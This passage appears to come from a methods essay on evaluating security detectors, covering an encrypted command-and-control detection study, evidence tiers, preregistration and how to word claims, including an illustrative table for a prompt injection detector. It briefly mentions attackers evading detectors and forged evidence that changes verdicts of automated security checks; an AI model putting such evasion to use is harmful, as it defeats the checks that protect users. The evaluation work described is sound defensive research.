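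When one result is supposed to build on another, Reynolds recommends comparing the system tested, the cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. In a security paper, for example, the control may have used an earlier version of the detector, or the stress test may count a changed plan as a successful attack while the primary test requires a completed transfer.

Two results can match on all five and still not combine. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 400 attacks, and human reviewers catch 90% of the same 400 attacks when they work alone. It is tempting to conclude that only two attacks would get past both. But the correct calculation is

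P(both miss) = P(detector misses) × P(reviewers miss | detector misses)

The 20 attacks that the detector missed may be the best disguised. If the reviewers catch only half of them, ten get through, so the team has to test the reviewers on those attacks.

Direct evidence can make part of the argument unnecessary. For example, if a company measures a detector on its own email, with reliable labels, it does not need to show that the synthetic result carries over to that email. Reynolds calls this "replacement" and points out that it supports the company's use of the detector but does not validate the benchmark.

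### A real case: encrypted attack traffic

After breaking into a computer, attackers usually control it through encrypted messages, known as command-and-control (C2) traffic. A detector cannot read these messages, but it can use the timing and size of the packets, or details of the handshake that sets up the encryption. *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An, 2026) tests whether combining the two kinds of information improves detection.

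A September 2026 study uses 17,577 connections from 62 real captures of Cobalt Strike, a tool popular with attackers. The study uses real captures because synthetic ones lack background noise, varied infrastructure and real user activity. This solves only part of the problem, since the harmless connections come from the same sandboxed machines rather than a working company. The labels are also incomplete. A connection counts as an attack if its destination is on a published list of addresses, and 20 of the captures contain no such connection.

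The best detector averages the outputs of four models and has an F1 of 0.878. A rule that always answers "attack" scores 0.711, because 55.1% of the connections are attacks. The detector's advantage over this rule is 0.167.

Combining the two kinds of information raises F1 by only 0.022 over the best model that uses one kind. The individual models' scores vary far more than this across the five test folds, with standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.18. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues write "observed improvement" and do not claim significance, because the smallest p-value their test can produce with five folds is 0.0625.

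They also introduced a leak on purpose to measure its effect. Their models replace each handshake fingerprint with the number of times it occurs, normally counted in the training data alone. Counting over the whole dataset raised the F1 of a handshake-only model by 0.28. Some fingerprints occur almost only in attacks, so the counts contained information about the test labels. Roth found that preprocessing errors had small effects on average, but this result shows that researchers cannot assume a particular error is harmless.

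The 0.28 must come from a different configuration than the handshake-only models in the final results. Those models score 0.762 and 0.829, and adding 0.28 to either would give an impossible F1 above 1. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues also describe the figure as about ten times larger than any real effect they measured. It is 13 times the gain from combining the two kinds of information, but less than three times the 0.109 that one model gained from features describing repeated connections.

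The strongest stress test replaced the packet and handshake features of each attack with values from randomly chosen harmless connections. All three configurations tested fell to an F1 of about 0.07, far below the trivial rule. This collapse is unsurprising, because the test assumes that the attacker can imitate harmless traffic perfectly and removes most of the information that the detectors use. When the attacker could forge only one kind of feature, the combined detector kept some of its ability to detect attacks, while a model that relied on that kind failed. Combining packet and handshake features may therefore make evasion harder even if it barely improves the ordinary score.

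Two other findings limit the primary result. At a false positive rate of 1%, the averaging detector with the best F1 found no attacks, while a model trained on both kinds of information together found 13.2%. Connections to the same destination share a label and several features, so the 17,577 connections form only 2,132 groups, of which 4.2% are attacks. If each group is counted once, always answering "attack" would have an F1 of about 0.08, so even the trivial baseline's score depends heavily on the unit of analysis.

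The evidence supports a modest advantage over the trivial rule on these captures, but shows no clear benefit from combining the two kinds of information on ordinary traffic. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues therefore present the study as evidence about evaluation methods and do not claim that the detector is ready for use.

### What evidence tiers rank

Some recent papers label the strength of their evidence, but the labels rank different things. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, rank 87 studies by the setting of the test:

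| Tier | Setting | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Real operations or field data | 9 |
| 2 | Public benchmarks, or simulations with explicit threat scenarios | 65 |
| 3 | Limited or synthetic data, simplified simulations, or no quantitative test | 13 |

Under this scheme, CIC IDS 2017 counts as Tier 2 because it is a public benchmark, although its traffic is simulated and contains the artifacts that Flood and colleagues found. A study with better synthetic data could be placed in Tier 3. Ndichu and colleagues say that their tiers describe the context of the evidence, not its scientific merit. They also found only one study that tested its method in more than one environment.

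*When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* instead ranks results by how much freedom the researchers had to change the analysis. A result is "sealed" if they set the labels aside before any analysis and revealed them once, and "pre-registered" if they fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before downloading the data. A "frozen protocol" result comes from code that was fixed before it was run and gave identical output when run twice. "Post hoc" results come from later analyses of labels already revealed, and "retrospective" results come from analyses in which the researchers could see the labels throughout.

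A study on a company's real network could be in Tier 1 for its setting and still be retrospective, so a paper should report both the setting and the timing of the decisions.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system for checking claims and ranks the methods of checking. A claim can be labelled "VERIFIED" only if the method is decisive, meaning that it can settle the exact question either way. A claim checked by a weaker method can be labelled "SUPPORTED", with a list of the assumptions that a sceptic would have to accept. For a synthetic test, one such assumption might be that real attackers write prompts like those in the templates.

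### Fixing the plan beforehand

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, data splits, analysis and decision rules before seeing the results. Ghifiardi and Rachman published such a plan in November 2026 for improving the language model in their security analyser. They aim to raise the share of explanations that cite only code the model has seen. An explanation that cites nothing now counts as a failure.

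The plan divides the cases by file, so related findings stay together, and the software refuses any run that uses held-out cases during development. An independent evaluator sets the smallest improvement that counts before any candidate runs. The decision then depends on the interval and the seven checks:

| Result | Label | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the interval is above the threshold, and all checks pass | Strict | Can become the default |
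| Only the estimate itself is above the threshold | Relaxed | Can be an option that users turn on |
| Anything else | Soft | Research only |

Before the review board sees a Strict or Relaxed candidate, the team must run an ablation that removes the candidate's change and test the candidate on a second set of cases made differently. This is close to the order of controls and stress tests described above.

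The plan also forbids stopping early because the results look good. Without this rule, a team could test for significance after every batch and stop at the first significant result. Testing five times at equal intervals raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. If the evidence is too weak to decide, Ghifiardi and Rachman will report the result as inconclusive.

The plan has not been run yet, and the published version does not specify the minimum improvement required, so readers cannot judge how demanding that requirement will be. The current test set has only 33 synthetic cases, so the plan rules out any claim about real code without a separate test. It also rules out saying that the model "learned" anything in the first round, which changes only the prompt or the context.

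Software can help enforce a plan. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the experiment will not start unless the plan is identical to the saved version. The plan gives a null result the same prominence as a positive one. When one part of the experiment failed five times, the researchers recorded it as missing instead of estimating a value. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) goes further by wording the claim for each possible outcome in advance. Three of its planned criteria failed, and it reports all three.

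*Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) combines preregistration with controls to test whether forged evidence can change the verdicts of automated security checks. The researchers recorded a hash of their predictions before writing any attacks. As a control, they shortened the evidence without adding anything false. This changed none of 161 verdicts, so loss of evidence alone does not explain the changes that the forgeries caused.

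The word "preregistered" can describe very different safeguards. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026), it means the researchers saved and hashed the plan in their own repository, without depositing it in an outside registry. A hash shows that a file has not changed, but readers also need a trustworthy record of when the researchers made it.

Preregistration cannot make a bad test valid. If Ahmed and Abbas had preregistered their original grader, it would still have labelled authorised behaviour as attacks. Le advises researchers to write down, before the study, what observation would lead them to report that the approach did not work. Doing this might help them notice that a grader cannot record a success under clean conditions.

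### Matching the wording to the evidence

Le assigns each research method a form of claim it can support. A claim from a machine learning experiment begins "On this data, under this split". Le also suggests keeping a table beside the draft that links every claim to the run, log or table behind it.

Oh found that claims of superiority often go beyond the evidence. On ten public leaderboards, Oh compared pairs of leading models and checked whether the one with the better average also won on more than 60% of the tasks, had more than a negligible lead, and kept its lead when a fifth of the tasks were removed. Depending on the leaderboard, 39 to 75% of the comparisons failed at least one check. Some failures are expected when a comparison has to pass three checks, and Oh does not ask models to pass them all. Oh asks only that authors write "ranks first on this benchmark" when that is all they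 have shown.

If the interval for the difference between two detectors runs from −4 to +6 percentage points, this null result does not show that they are equally good. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes inferring equivalence from such a result as a misuse of its method. To claim equivalence, researchers have to choose before the test the largest difference that would not matter, such as 2 points. As *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* explains, the interval must then lie entirely within that margin. A test at the 5% level uses the 90% interval.

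The table applies these principles to a prompt injection detector, with invented results. It is a suggestion, not an accepted standard.

| Pattern of evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| High score, no controls | "It flagged 95% of the attack prompts in this test", with no explanation of why |
| High score, failed control | "This test cannot show whether the detector recognises attacks" |
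| Passed controls, no stress tests | "It detects attacks from new templates by this generator" |
| Passed controls and succeeded on an independent second generator | "It detects these types of attack from both generators" |
| Mixed stress tests | "It detects direct commands but misses most encoded ones", in the abstract as well |
| Stops fixed attacks but not an attacker who adapts | "It stops these known attacks, but an attacker who knows the defence can evade it" |
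| Passed controls and succeeded on recorded attacks | "It detected 78% of the attacks recorded at these two companies in 2026" |
| Interval for the gain includes zero | "We could not distinguish it from the baseline" |
| Interval lies within a margin chosen beforehand | "Its detection rate is within 2 points of the baseline's" |
| No overall gain, but a gain in one group found afterwards | "It may help with long prompts, which a new test would have to confirm" |

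All of this may be too much work for an early study. Building a second generator, collecting real attacks or hiring people to break a defence can each take longer than the original experiment. As with ablations, a team can postpone such tests if it keeps its claims modest.

Oh points out that changing the wording requires no new experiments, but acknowledges that cautious authors are at a disadvantage as long as reviewers reward bold claims. Oh therefore wants conferences to change their guidelines.

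Even early work needs basic controls, such as running the agent without an attack or regrading a recorded run with only the condition label changed. These checks usually take little time, and without them a claim may be false even for the data tested.
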